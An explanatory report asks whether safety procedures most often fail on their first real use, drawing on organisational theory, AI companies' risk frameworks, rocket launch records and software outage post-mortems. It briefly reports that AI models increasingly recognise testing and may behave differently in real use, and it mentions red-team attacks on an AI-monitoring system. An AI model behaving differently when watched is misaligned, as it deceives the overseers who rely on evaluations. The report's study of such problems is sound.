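# Why new safety procedures are most likely to fail on their first real use

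## What counts as a first real use, and when it is hollow

A safety procedure is a fixed set of steps that people follow to catch a danger before it does harm. Surgical teams read checklists aloud before they operate, software companies review code before they release it, brokers put automatic limits on trading, and AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities. People often suspect that such procedures are most likely to fail the first time they matter, however complete they look on paper. No single study appears to have tested that claim across fields, so it is still a hypothesis, and the evidence against it deserves as much attention as the evidence for it.

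In an invented case, a company sets up a five-member board to decide whether its new products are safe to release. The rules give the board a form to complete and the power to stop a launch. The members receive their first test results on a Monday night and meet on Tuesday, when the company has already announced the product for Thursday. They work through the form, ask some sensible questions and sign, and the minutes record a complete review.

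The first real use of a procedure is the first time people apply it to a live case in which its result is supposed to decide something. The Tuesday meeting qualifies because the product was real and the launch was supposed to depend on the board's signature. A training day does not qualify, because members practise on last year's product and decide nothing. Neither does a technical test, which checks that the form opens and reaches the right inboxes. A dry run comes closest, since people rehearse the whole procedure, but its result does not bind anyone. Routine use comes later. By the thirtieth meeting, the members know how long the form takes and which engineers give straight answers, and the main worry becomes drift, the gradual departure of practice from the written procedure.

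One procedure can have several first real uses. If the board approves everything for two years and then refuses a product, that refusal is the first real use of its power to stop a launch, and nobody knows until then whether the sales department will obey. A fault in that part of the rules would be a latent defect, which is present from the start but has no effect until a particular condition occurs. The number of past meetings is a poor guide to how much of the procedure people have used.

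A first real use can end in four ways. The procedure may work, and a well-founded approval counts as working as much as a refusal. It may visibly fail, as when the test results never arrive and the meeting breaks up. People may bypass it; for example, the chief executive launches without calling the board, or a manager relabels the product as a minor update, which the board does not review. Or the execution may be hollow, meaning that people record the steps as done although the run could not have changed the decision. A visible failure embarrasses someone, who then has a reason to repair the procedure. A bypass leaves a gap in the files. Hollow execution leaves the same signed file as a success, so it is the hardest of the four to learn from.

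### A test for hollowness

Three questions help tell a hollow run from a real one. Could the run have returned a "no"? Did anyone have the time and authority to act on that answer? Did anything change as a result?

The invented board could have said "no" if its form lists findings that would rule out a launch, but not if the form has only boxes for "considered" and "discussed". The board also lacks time and authority. Two days is too short to repeat a test or repair a fault, and calling off an announced launch probably takes the chief executive, who is not in the room. Whether the meeting is hollow also depends on which decision is being judged, since a meeting that is hollow as a decision about launching could still be a real decision about printing a warning on the box.

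Whether the review changed anything is harder to interpret, because a sound product can pass an honest review unchanged. A review that never delays, amends or refuses anything over many runs becomes hard to take seriously, but a first use is only one run, so an unaltered launch is weak evidence either way. The judgement then has to rest mostly on whether the review could end in a "no" and whether that "no" could be acted on. Anyone with the rules and the calendar can check both before the meeting.

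English courts have dealt with a similar problem in public consultations, which an authority can hold after it has made up its mind. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), the Court of Appeal set out four requirements that the barrister Stephen Sedley had proposed in an earlier case. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. According to a barristers' case note, Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court has approved these requirements, and "formative stage" means early enough to influence the outcome. The invented board would fail the formative-stage requirement and probably the one on adequate time. An authority can meet all four requirements and still do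 what it first proposed, which is a reason to treat a change of plan as a sign of a real run and not as a condition of one.

### Decoupling, with and without bad faith

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers a sociological theory of why organisations keep procedures that do not affect their work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures (departments, policies, programmes) because the outside world expects a proper organisation to have them. These structures bring legitimacy, and with it money, staff and protection from blame. The formal rules often conflict with the demands of daily work, so organisations let what people do differ from what the rules require. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. In one example, about safety, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them.

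Meyer and Rowan's account of inspection applies most directly to first runs. A serious inspection can record failings that would damage the organisation's standing, and it offends colleagues by implying that they may not be competent or honest. Organisations of this kind therefore keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. A member of the invented board who asked for another week would be telling the engineers, in front of their managers, that their word was not enough. Overlooking a thin test result is easier, and everyone at the table can do so while believing that the others have done their jobs. Meyer and Rowan wrote that such confidence is "in no way fraudulent".

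The paper is theoretical. It offers propositions and ideas for studies but no measurements of safety procedures, and it leaves open whether decoupling does harm in the long run. It does predict more decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge results. This plausibly applies to safety reviews, because the result of a successful review is that an accident doesn't happen.

Later fieldwork supports a mixed picture of motives. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than the firm did, managers did it deliberately, according to how they saw their interests. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, the gap emerged without a plan, and its shape depended on how far managers agreed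 about their situation. A hollow run can therefore involve deceit but doesn't prove it, and the test for hollowness doesn't depend on motive.

Overload can also make a procedure hollow without anyone intending it. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes governments in poor countries that copy the outward form of successful institutions without their function. It cites a 1996 survey in selected Indian states that found 48 percent of teachers absent from government schools in rural areas. Donors and governments then make matters worse by giving such bodies tasks that are too complex, too soon, which the paper calls premature load bearing. *Capability Traps?*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, warned that the strain can make capability "weaken (if not collapse)". Both papers are about whole states over decades, so applying them to a committee in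 its first week is an analogy. It is a close one, because the invented board's first decision was the company's hardest, and its members had not yet refused even a trivial request.

A procedure can also fail when people follow it faithfully. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which people do what the policy requires but it does not achieve its purpose. They considered the second gap more common and more consequential. The test for hollowness catches only part of this second gap. A board with real power to refuse would pass it, but would still fail to stop the danger if the results it read came from a test that measured the wrong thing.

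### What an AI risk framework is

AI companies have written procedures of this sort, called risk frameworks, for their most capable models. Each framework is a published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

Under these frameworks, the company first runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. It compares the results with a threshold, the level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If the model has reached it, the company must put those safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere, and others stop customers from misusing the model. Someone in authority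 then decides whether development or release may go ahead. Finally, the company publishes its test results in a report, often called a system card or model card.

A framework's halting conditions are what allow it to stop development or deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compared twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve included safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only Cohere's had neither halting condition. If a company's framework has no such condition, there is little reason, even before the first test, to expect that a run of the procedure could stop anything.

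Some of these rules have now had their first real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025. They did so either because the models had set off early warnings or because they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. The evaluations therefore changed what the developers did. But the report also says that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently in real use, so a company can run every promised evaluation and still be misled.

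### How little outsiders know about compliance

Whether companies follow their frameworks in full is much harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance "remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and no standardised external audits exist. They also listed a gap in the evidence on whether voluntary commitments are kept.

Even inside a company, senior managers, directors and employees on other projects may know little more than the public about how its safety framework operates, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that independent reviewers check compliance, and it separates this from a review of adequacy, which assesses whether the framework would control the risk even if the company followed it. A company could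 therefore pass one review and fail the other. This distinction is similar to Bromley and Powell's.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scoring of the documents. It marked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54 percent. The criteria are deliberately demanding, the scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped the company G42 write its framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewriting of its policy in February 2026.

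According to the detailed findings, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Both problems make a first use more likely to be hollow, because they make it less likely that anyone would say "no" and that someone could act on it.

All of this concerns what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a company might do more than it publishes, or less, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits. As an example of a company doing less, they cited xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation remains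 unclear.

A company can change its framework before anyone tests its conduct against it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found 392 material changes for which the company had published some account of the revision. A reader could not properly identify 64 percent of these changes from that account. In about half of those cases, the company had named the general area but not what had changed. Across all the version pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were more often silent about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Zhu considered this imbalance consistent with decoupling but drew no conclusion about intent. Language models did much of the coding and no second human checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the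 findings. At a first real use, an auditor who has only the current text may therefore pass a run that would have failed under the text from a year earlier.

Outside scrutiny has grown since the *International AI Safety Report* appeared. In March 2026 METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR also described how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. These efforts examined one report and one system, so they fall short of a regular audit of compliance.

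### Five causes of a failed first run

Five causes of failed or hollow first runs recur in surgery, software, finance and AI, and any of them could have affected the invented board. A step may be untested, so that the board discovers only during the first run that outside members cannot open the confidential results. The people may be unpractised, like a surgical team with a new checklist, and unsure who should speak first. Others may work around the control, as when a product team learns what it must report on the form and splits a risky feature into pieces too small to report. The wording may be unclear and the deadline close, as in OpenAI's testing of its model GPT-4o, and the board might then count whatever review it can finish before Thursday as "adequate review". Or the coverage may be incomplete, so that the rules don't require the board to review the dangerous component.

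## How the chance of failure changes with repeated use

A new procedure can fail on its first run because it has many steps that nobody has yet carried out together, even when its wording is clear, the deadline is comfortable and nobody is trying to get round it. Suppose that a release review has 20 steps, all of them necessary, and that each works 97 percent of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all 20 work is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 percent. If each step works 99.5 percent of the time, the chance is about 90 percent. An inspector who checked the steps one at a time would find few problems in either case.

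The 54 percent figure is correct only if the steps fail independently. If a single cause, such as a missing password, tends to make several steps fail at once, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs, and the chance of a run with no failures is between 54 and 97 percent.

People also make more errors at each step when they are new to a task. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, re-examined a method that safety engineers use to estimate human error in industries such as nuclear power and rail. The method takes a basic error rate for a type of task and multiplies it for conditions that make errors more likely. Unfamiliarity with the task has a multiplier of about 17, compared with 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom. If a practised person gets each step wrong once in 1,000 attempts, they will complete 20 steps without error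 98 percent of the time. With 17 errors per 1,000 attempts, that falls to 71 percent.

The multiplier of 17 is a maximum and applies to someone wholly unfamiliar with the task. Bell and Williams screened about 25,000 papers and other sources, found 180 papers that met their criteria, and used expert judgement to settle the multipliers. Where they found no new evidence on a condition, they kept the old multiplier. They were confident that the conditions affect performance, but much less confident about how large the effects are.

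### What a clean run is worth

The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, uses a procedure's past record to estimate the chance that it will work next time. If the procedure has worked s times in n runs, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before the first run, when s and n are both zero, the estimate is one half. After one success it is two thirds, and after ten successes in ten runs it is 11/12, or about 92 percent.

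The formula assumes a uniform prior, which means it treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before any run. This is too pessimistic for most procedures, because the designers have usually seen something similar work. The result also depends on whether the formula is applied to the whole procedure or to each step. For the 20-step review, neither approach gives a figure that is much use as a forecast. Applying the formula to the whole review gives an even chance of a clean first run, while applying it to each step separately and multiplying the results gives one half to the power of 20, or about one in a million.

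The rule is more useful for showing how quickly an estimate changes over the first few runs. But the estimate can improve while the procedure stays the same. A review with a constant 10 percent chance of failure is as dangerous on its fiftieth use as on its first, although people know less about it on the first. The first use is actually riskier only if something gets better afterwards.

### Reliability growth

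Engineers call that improvement reliability growth. In 1964 J. T. Duane reported that when he plotted cumulative failures of aircraft accessories under development against cumulative test time, on logarithmic axes, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Larry Crow gave the pattern a statistical form in 1974, and according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), US defence programmes routinely treat his version as the standard model. For one-shot items, the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* counts missions or launches instead of hours, and one can count uses of a procedure in the same way.

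In this model, the expected number of failures over the first n uses is N(n) = λn^β, where λ is the number expected on the first use. The exponent β sets the direction and speed of change. Failures become less frequent if β is below 1, occur at a steady rate if it equals 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, N(n) is the square root of n. The first use then adds 1 expected failure, the second about 0.41, and the hundredth about 0.05 (√100 − √99). Half of the ten failures expected in 100 uses are expected in the first 25. These are average counts, not probabilities, because one run can contain several failures and another none.

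The model's most important assumption is that people find and fix faults between uses. They test the system, trace each failure to its cause, change the design and test again. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early, so the early fixes bring the largest gains. If a board records its problems but doesn't fix them, β is 1 and the chance of failure is the same at its hundredth meeting as at its first.

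The model also assumes that nothing except the fixes changes from one test to the next. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers first test and repair in the cold. If they then test it in the heat, its reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults. Similarly, a review board that had learned to assess chatbots might become less reliable when it assessed its first robot.

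The formula is least reliable for the first use, the one this report is most concerned with. When β is below 1, the predicted failure rate approaches infinity as test time approaches zero, and no real system behaves like that. Counting whole uses avoids the infinity, but an estimate for the first use still depends heavily on a curve that engineers fitted to later uses.

### The record of new rockets

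Rocket launches give an unusually clear count of failures on each successive use because each launch has a definite result. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, an article by Slingshot, a company that keeps a launch database, lists orbital rockets that first flew in 2010 or later. They failed on 18 of 40 first flights, 7 of 26 second flights, 1 of 18 third flights, 2 of 13 fourth flights and none of 12 fifth flights.

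Part of this fall could come from companies abandoning their worst rockets, leaving only the better ones to fly again. The 12 rockets that reached a fifth flight allow a fairer comparison, because the same rockets are counted for each flight. Four of them failed on the first flight, one on the second, none on the third, two on the fourth and none on the fifth. The first flight still had the most failures, but the numbers are very small.

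Experienced developers' early flights fail less often. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, by NASA analysts Cross and Vesely (2018), reports that 15 of 151 first and second flights (about one in ten) failed when the developer had at least five earlier successes. The analysts counted a significantly modified model as a new rocket, so experience probably doesn't explain the whole difference from Slingshot's figures.

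Cross and Vesely also applied the multi-step case to a hypothetical rocket with five engines, two solid motors, electronics, and the mechanisms that separate its parts in flight. They used historical records to estimate each component's failure rate on a first flight, ranging from about 0.2 percent for the steering of one engine to 2 percent for an upper-stage engine. Adding up the risks gave a 13.4 percent chance of failure on the rocket's first flight. The estimate fell to 7 percent after one successful flight and 1.3 percent after ten.

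| Use | Rule of succession: estimated chance of failure after only clean runs | Power law with λ = 1, β = 0.5: expected failures | Cross and Vesely: estimated chance of failure after only clean flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 1.00 | 13.4% |
| 2nd | 33% | 0.41 | 7.0% |
| 6th | 14% | 0.21 | 2.4% |
| 11th | 8% | 0.15 | 1.3% |

The tenfold fall in the last column is calculated by assuming ten flights without a failure, not measured. The figures closely fit a version of the rule of succession with a more optimistic prior, so some of the fall reflects growing confidence in a rocket that may not have changed. But Cross and Vesely did find that failures in the historical record became rarer over the early flights and looked more or less random after about ten. In a study of more than 800 US and European launches, the Aerospace Corporation (2019) also found that experience was one of the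 most significant factors in launch reliability.

### Failures that come later

A machine's failure rate often follows a bathtub curve over its lifetime. It starts high because of design mistakes and bad components, then falls and stays low and flat for most of the machine's useful life, and finally rises as parts wear out. Only the early part of the curve supports the hypothesis that failure is most likely on first use.

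In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones examined 14 sets of failure times, nearly all from US military handbooks. In ten sets, the failure rate fell to an average of 17 percent of its starting value, mostly over roughly the first six failures. In the other four, it rose to between two and five times its starting value.

A fall in the failure rate in ten of the 14 sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jones took the starting rate from the time of the first failure alone. By that measure, a system with a constant failure rate would appear to improve about 63 percent of the time. The size of the falls is stronger evidence. In five of the sets, the final rate was less than a tenth of the starting rate.

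Procedures don't wear out as machine parts do, but people can stop following them. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied a friendly-fire accident that happened in 1994. According to the trade magazine ISHN, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 peacekeepers. Snook attributed the accident to a drift away from procedures, which he called practical drift.

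In *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, Leemann (2011) explains the process using an imagined company with a new safety system. Its designers plan for the worst case and write tight rules. Employees obey at first, to avoid punishment. As they gain experience, they find that some rules don't suit the work, so they take shortcuts, which look more sensible with each uneventful day. Each group assumes that the others still follow the original rules. This does no visible harm until a rare event makes the groups depend on one another. Management often responds to the resulting accident by tightening the rules, which in Snook's view allows even more drift.

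If this is right, compliance is best at the start and the serious failure comes after a long run of apparent success. On a first run, staff may be less skilled but more compliant than they will be later. Snook built the theory from a single accident, and it gives no rate at which drift sets in, so it can't show that late failures outnumber early ones. It does show why it isn't safe to assume that the chance of failure keeps falling for procedures people use every day.

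### Why first failures are hard to count

On a first use, the designers are often present, managers are often watching, and someone has probably picked a suitable place to begin, so early results can be better than later ones. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* found this pattern in an energy-saving programme run by the company Opower, using data from 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated how well the programme would work at the next 101. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had been more likely to adopt it, and their customers responded more. Utilities also started with households that used a lot of energy, so the effect shrank as they expanded.

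Safety managers have the same reasons to start with a willing team and an easy case, so a good first result may depend more on the team than on the procedure. The comparison is imperfect because saving energy is not a safety procedure, and choosing favourable sites is different from giving a first run extra attention.

Novelty can protect a procedure that has to withstand an opponent. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied the time between a program's release and the disclosure of its first security flaws. They found an early quiet period, which they called the honeymoon effect, and explained it by the time attackers need to get to know a new program. In a decade of data, they found that factors outside the software influenced the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did.

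The honeymoon also makes failures hard to date. If an attacker finds a latent defect two years after release, dating the failure by its discovery counts it as late, although the software was just as defective on its first day. The same happens if a review board's test measures the wrong thing from the first meeting but nobody notices until the twentieth. Records that date failures by discovery therefore undercount faulty first uses, and hollow runs make this worse because their files look like those of successful runs.

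Publicity has the opposite effect. A failed debut makes a better story than a failed thirty-first run, so people hear about more failed debuts. After SpaceX's first Falcon 1 rocket crashed in 2006, many commentators said that most new rockets fail on their first flight. The Space Review counted 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures among the debuts of rocket families since Sputnik, so the commentators were wrong, but not by much. The hypothesis can still hold, because it requires only that a first use be more likely to fail than later ones, even if first uses usually succeed.

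How far these biases cancel out is unknown, so a collection of famous first-use failures is poor evidence of how often first uses fail. Counts that include successes, as the rocket figures do, are much better evidence, but records of ordinary safety procedures seldom include them.

### How early habits set

A first use can matter more than later ones even if it is no more likely to fail. In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) followed the introduction of new process technologies in three manufacturing and service organisations. They found that users explored and modified a technology for a relatively brief period after its introduction, before routine took over and the arrangements began to "congeal", often with problems still unresolved. Later changes came in episodes, when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. A companion article for managers,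 *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, describes effort and attention as falling dramatically after the first few months of use.

The study covers production technology at three organisations, so applying it to safety procedures takes some guesswork. But the same mechanism could plausibly affect the invented release board. If its members accept test results on a Monday night for a Tuesday meeting, the engineers will plan the next launch around a Monday-night delivery. By the fifth launch, several departments would have to change their schedules to give a member a week to read the results. The first meeting may therefore do lasting damage to the review process even if the product it approves is safe.

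This finding also weakens the case for steady reliability growth. The power law depends on people continuing to find and fix faults, and Tyre and Orlikowski found that people mostly stop doing this. Faults that survive the first few months may remain until an accident exposes them.

### Procedures that stay new

A team that uses a checklist five times a day reaches its hundredth use in under three weeks. A company that uses a procedure twice a year takes five years to reach the eleventh use, and by then several of the people who ran the first one have probably left. Their replacements are unfamiliar with the task, however many times the company has done it. Long gaps between uses also make it harder to fix problems. If attention fades after a few months, it may be gone before the second use, which is the first chance to test any fixes.

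Even a perfect record is weak evidence that a rarely used procedure is reliable, since ten uses without a failure can't rule out a fault that appears once in a hundred. Drift is probably a smaller danger for such a procedure, because it develops through frequent, uneventful repetition. The most important part of the bathtub curve here is the early period, when the failure rate is high.

Rewriting the procedure between uses, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy, raises its chance of failure back towards that of a first use, by an amount that depends on how much changes. When Cross and Vesely accounted for components of their hypothetical rocket that had already been proven on other rockets, their estimate of its first-flight risk fell from 13.4 to about 9 percent. Steps that people have already practised can likewise lower the risk of a rewritten procedure, provided that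 the new steps don't disrupt them. But if a company replaces half of a 20-step review before each use, every run contains ten steps that nobody has tried. If each of those has a 97 percent chance of working, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one fails.

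## Untested steps in software controls

A step needed only in certain circumstances can also stay untried through a long series of clean runs. Software has many such steps. Programmers write instructions of the form "if X is true, do Y", and the computer skips Y while X is false. If X stays false, a company can install a protective control on every machine it owns, test it and watch it work for months without discovering a latent defect in Y.

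After a large outage, software companies often publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and what they will change. Post-mortems from CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare describe in detail how untested steps in software controls failed. The companies wrote them partly to reassure customers, so their accounts of the technical sequence of events are more reliable than their claims about what would have prevented the outage.

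### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program, the Falcon sensor, that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. To add new detection patterns, CrowdStrike sends the sensor small data files instead of replacing the program. In February 2024 it added a template for patterns for detecting attackers who misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

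CrowdStrike ran automated tests with a fixed set of 12 cases, followed by a stress test. In all of them the 21st field held a wildcard, an entry that matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. Another program, the Content Validator, checked each file before release. Its checks were also based on the sensor supplying 21 values, so it passed files that the sensor could not handle. The first file went out on 5 March, and three more followed in April. All four performed as expected, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

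At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a pattern that set a specific criterion for the 21st field, which made the sensor look for the 21st value for the first time. The sensor read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding airlines and disrupting hospitals on several continents. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, but this protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Engineers at first had to repair machines by hand. By 29 July, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online.

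CrowdStrike then corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and added tests that put a specific criterion in each field of every template. It also began to release pattern files in stages. Previously, it had staged new versions of the sensor program, which contained the fault, but not the files that could trigger it.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

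When customers' software sends a request to Google Cloud, a program called Service Control checks, among other things, that the customer has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much it may use. On 29 May 2025 Google added another quota check. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reprints Google's report on what happened next.

Google released the new code region by region. The part that later failed ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change was made during the rollout. The engineers had built in a "red button" that could turn off that part of the program.

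On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies quota policies around the world within seconds, so the new code read the blank fields in every region almost at once. The code had no instructions for handling them, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again. BTW Media (2025) reported that the outage affected more than 50 cloud services and lasted more than seven hours.

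Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had used the red button to turn off the faulty part everywhere within 40. The button was two weeks old and this was probably its first real use, so its success counts against the hypothesis. But when Service Control restarted in some of the larger regions, many copies started together and overloaded the database they all read from, because nobody had programmed them to wait for random intervals. The region us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

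Google promised to spread such data gradually and to let requests through if a quota check breaks. It also promised to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. According to the report, a flag would have let Google catch the fault in staging, the test copy of the system. But that seems to require a policy with blank fields in staging too, because without one the faulty code would not have run even if Google had turned on the new check for everybody.

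### Cloudflare, December 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters traffic according to rules. If a rule causes problems, engineers can quickly disable it with an off-switch that the company calls a killswitch. According to Cloudflare (2025), they had used the killswitch successfully several times before 5 December 2025, and they followed the standard procedure for it that day.

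That morning they were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, and nobody needed it at the time, so they turned it off. The tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which triggers another group of rules, and nobody had ever applied the killswitch to a rule of that type.

The killswitch correctly made the system skip the rule, but code that ran afterwards looked for the rule's results, found none and failed. Visitors received error messages instead of web pages. The bug had been in the code for many years. The outage lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and hit customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves.

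Cloudflare was releasing the React protection gradually, but it turned off the testing tool through a system that sent changes to the whole network within seconds. It had started work on making such changes gradual after a similar outage on 18 November, but had not finished. By May 2026, it had moved most internal configuration changes to a gradual system that can reverse them automatically. It had also built backup routes for emergency access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April.

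### A safety improvement that failed on its first run

This repair programme, called Code Orange: Fail Small, caused an outage of its own. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these by hand on request. Manual work so close to the live network was risky, so engineers wrote an automatic task to replace it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain why the task removed addresses that customers were still using.

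The engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow to remove an address, but not the task running by itself. The mock data in their staging system was also not realistic enough to reveal the problem. The task was supposed to request a list of the address blocks awaiting deletion, but its request left the relevant setting empty, so the database service returned a list of every block.

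The release finished at 17:46 UTC on 20 February, and the task began running ten minutes later. It withdrew about 1,100 of the blocks customers had brought, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it at 18:46. The task worked through the list gradually, which limited the harm. Cloudflare restored the last blocks at 23:03 and planned to make the format of such requests stricter, keep snapshots for restoring settings quickly, and automatically stop deletions that are too fast or too broad.

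This outage fits the hypothesis best of the four because a new safety measure failed the first time it ran on live data. The older controls had worked before, and each failed under a new condition.

### Installations and conditions

| Incident | When the fault entered the software | What first triggered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | February 2024 | A specific criterion in the 21st field | About five months |
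| Google Cloud, 2025 | 29 May 2025 | A policy with blank fields | 14 days |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Many years earlier | The killswitch applied to an "execute" rule | Many years |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | 20 February 2026 | The task's first live run | 10 minutes |

Coverage of installations is the share of machines or regions that have a control. It is easy to measure and rises steadily during a rollout. Coverage of conditions is the share of possible operating conditions under which the control has actually run, which is harder to measure and may not rise at all.

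Extra installations do help reveal faults when conditions vary from machine to machine. Suppose a control fails on an unusual combination of hardware found on one machine in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 machines has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 50,000 has more than a 99 percent chance. But if a central update introduces the condition, every machine encounters it at about the same time. Installing the Falcon sensor on another million computers in June 2024 would have revealed nothing about the 21st field.

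A clean record can mislead in the same way. After CrowdStrike's four successful updates, the rule of succession would give the next one a 5/6 chance of working, or about 83 percent. But none of the four had used the 21st field, so the rule would still give one half for the first update that did.

CrowdStrike and Google had both released the faulty code in stages, but the data that triggered the fault then went out almost everywhere at once. Cloudflare's killswitch also used a fast route. Fast routes exist because a defence against a new attack is less useful if it takes a week to arrive. Releasing data in stages as well would limit the damage, but it would slow delivery somewhat.

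The hypothesis risks becoming true by definition, because almost any software failure is the first of its kind if one describes the circumstances narrowly enough. If one instead counts uses of the whole control, CrowdStrike's crash was a failure on the fifth update, and Cloudflare's killswitch was an old tool that failed after several successes. The idea of a first use is helpful here only if engineers can list the untried conditions in advance.

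CrowdStrike could have listed the template's 21 fields, which would have shown that one of them had only ever held a wildcard. Cloudflare could have listed the types of rule and checked which ones the killswitch had been used on. Google had a harder task because data can be malformed in many ways, although blank fields are an obvious one to try.

Combinations of fields are much harder to test than single fields. CrowdStrike could have found its fault with only 21 tests, one for each field. But some faults appear only when several conditions coincide, and there are 1,330 ways to choose three fields out of 21. If each field can hold either a wildcard or a specific criterion, there are about 2.1 million possible arrangements (2^21).

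Microsoft had an outage of this sort on 12 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams service had moved to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. Even together, these conditions were within the normal range, but they exposed a defect in Windows that made the servers stop responding. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect had been dormant since July and that the outage reached 74 countries. Testing each condition separately would not have found the defect.

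### Why emergency paths get the least practice

Off-switches, backups and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version) are especially likely to contain untried steps, because daily work continues as usual when they are broken. Customers complain about a broken login page within minutes, but nobody complains about a broken backup until they need it. These controls are also hard to test. To try an off-switch on a live system, engineers have to turn off something that may be in use, and a full test of a backup requires a spare system large enough to hold the data.

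On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to clear a standby copy of the database but deleted about 300 gigabytes from the live one instead. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that staff then looked for the daily backups and found an empty folder. The backup program was too old for the database and had been stopping with an error. It had sent warnings by email, but the receiving server had rejected them. Nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for testing them.

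GitLab recovered with a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for other work. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

An emergency path also has to work when other systems have already failed. In June 2025, Google took about an hour to post its first public notice of an outage because the outage had taken down its status page. Cloudflare's outage that December cut GitLab's staff off from their feature flags and runbooks (written instructions for operating the system), according to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025).

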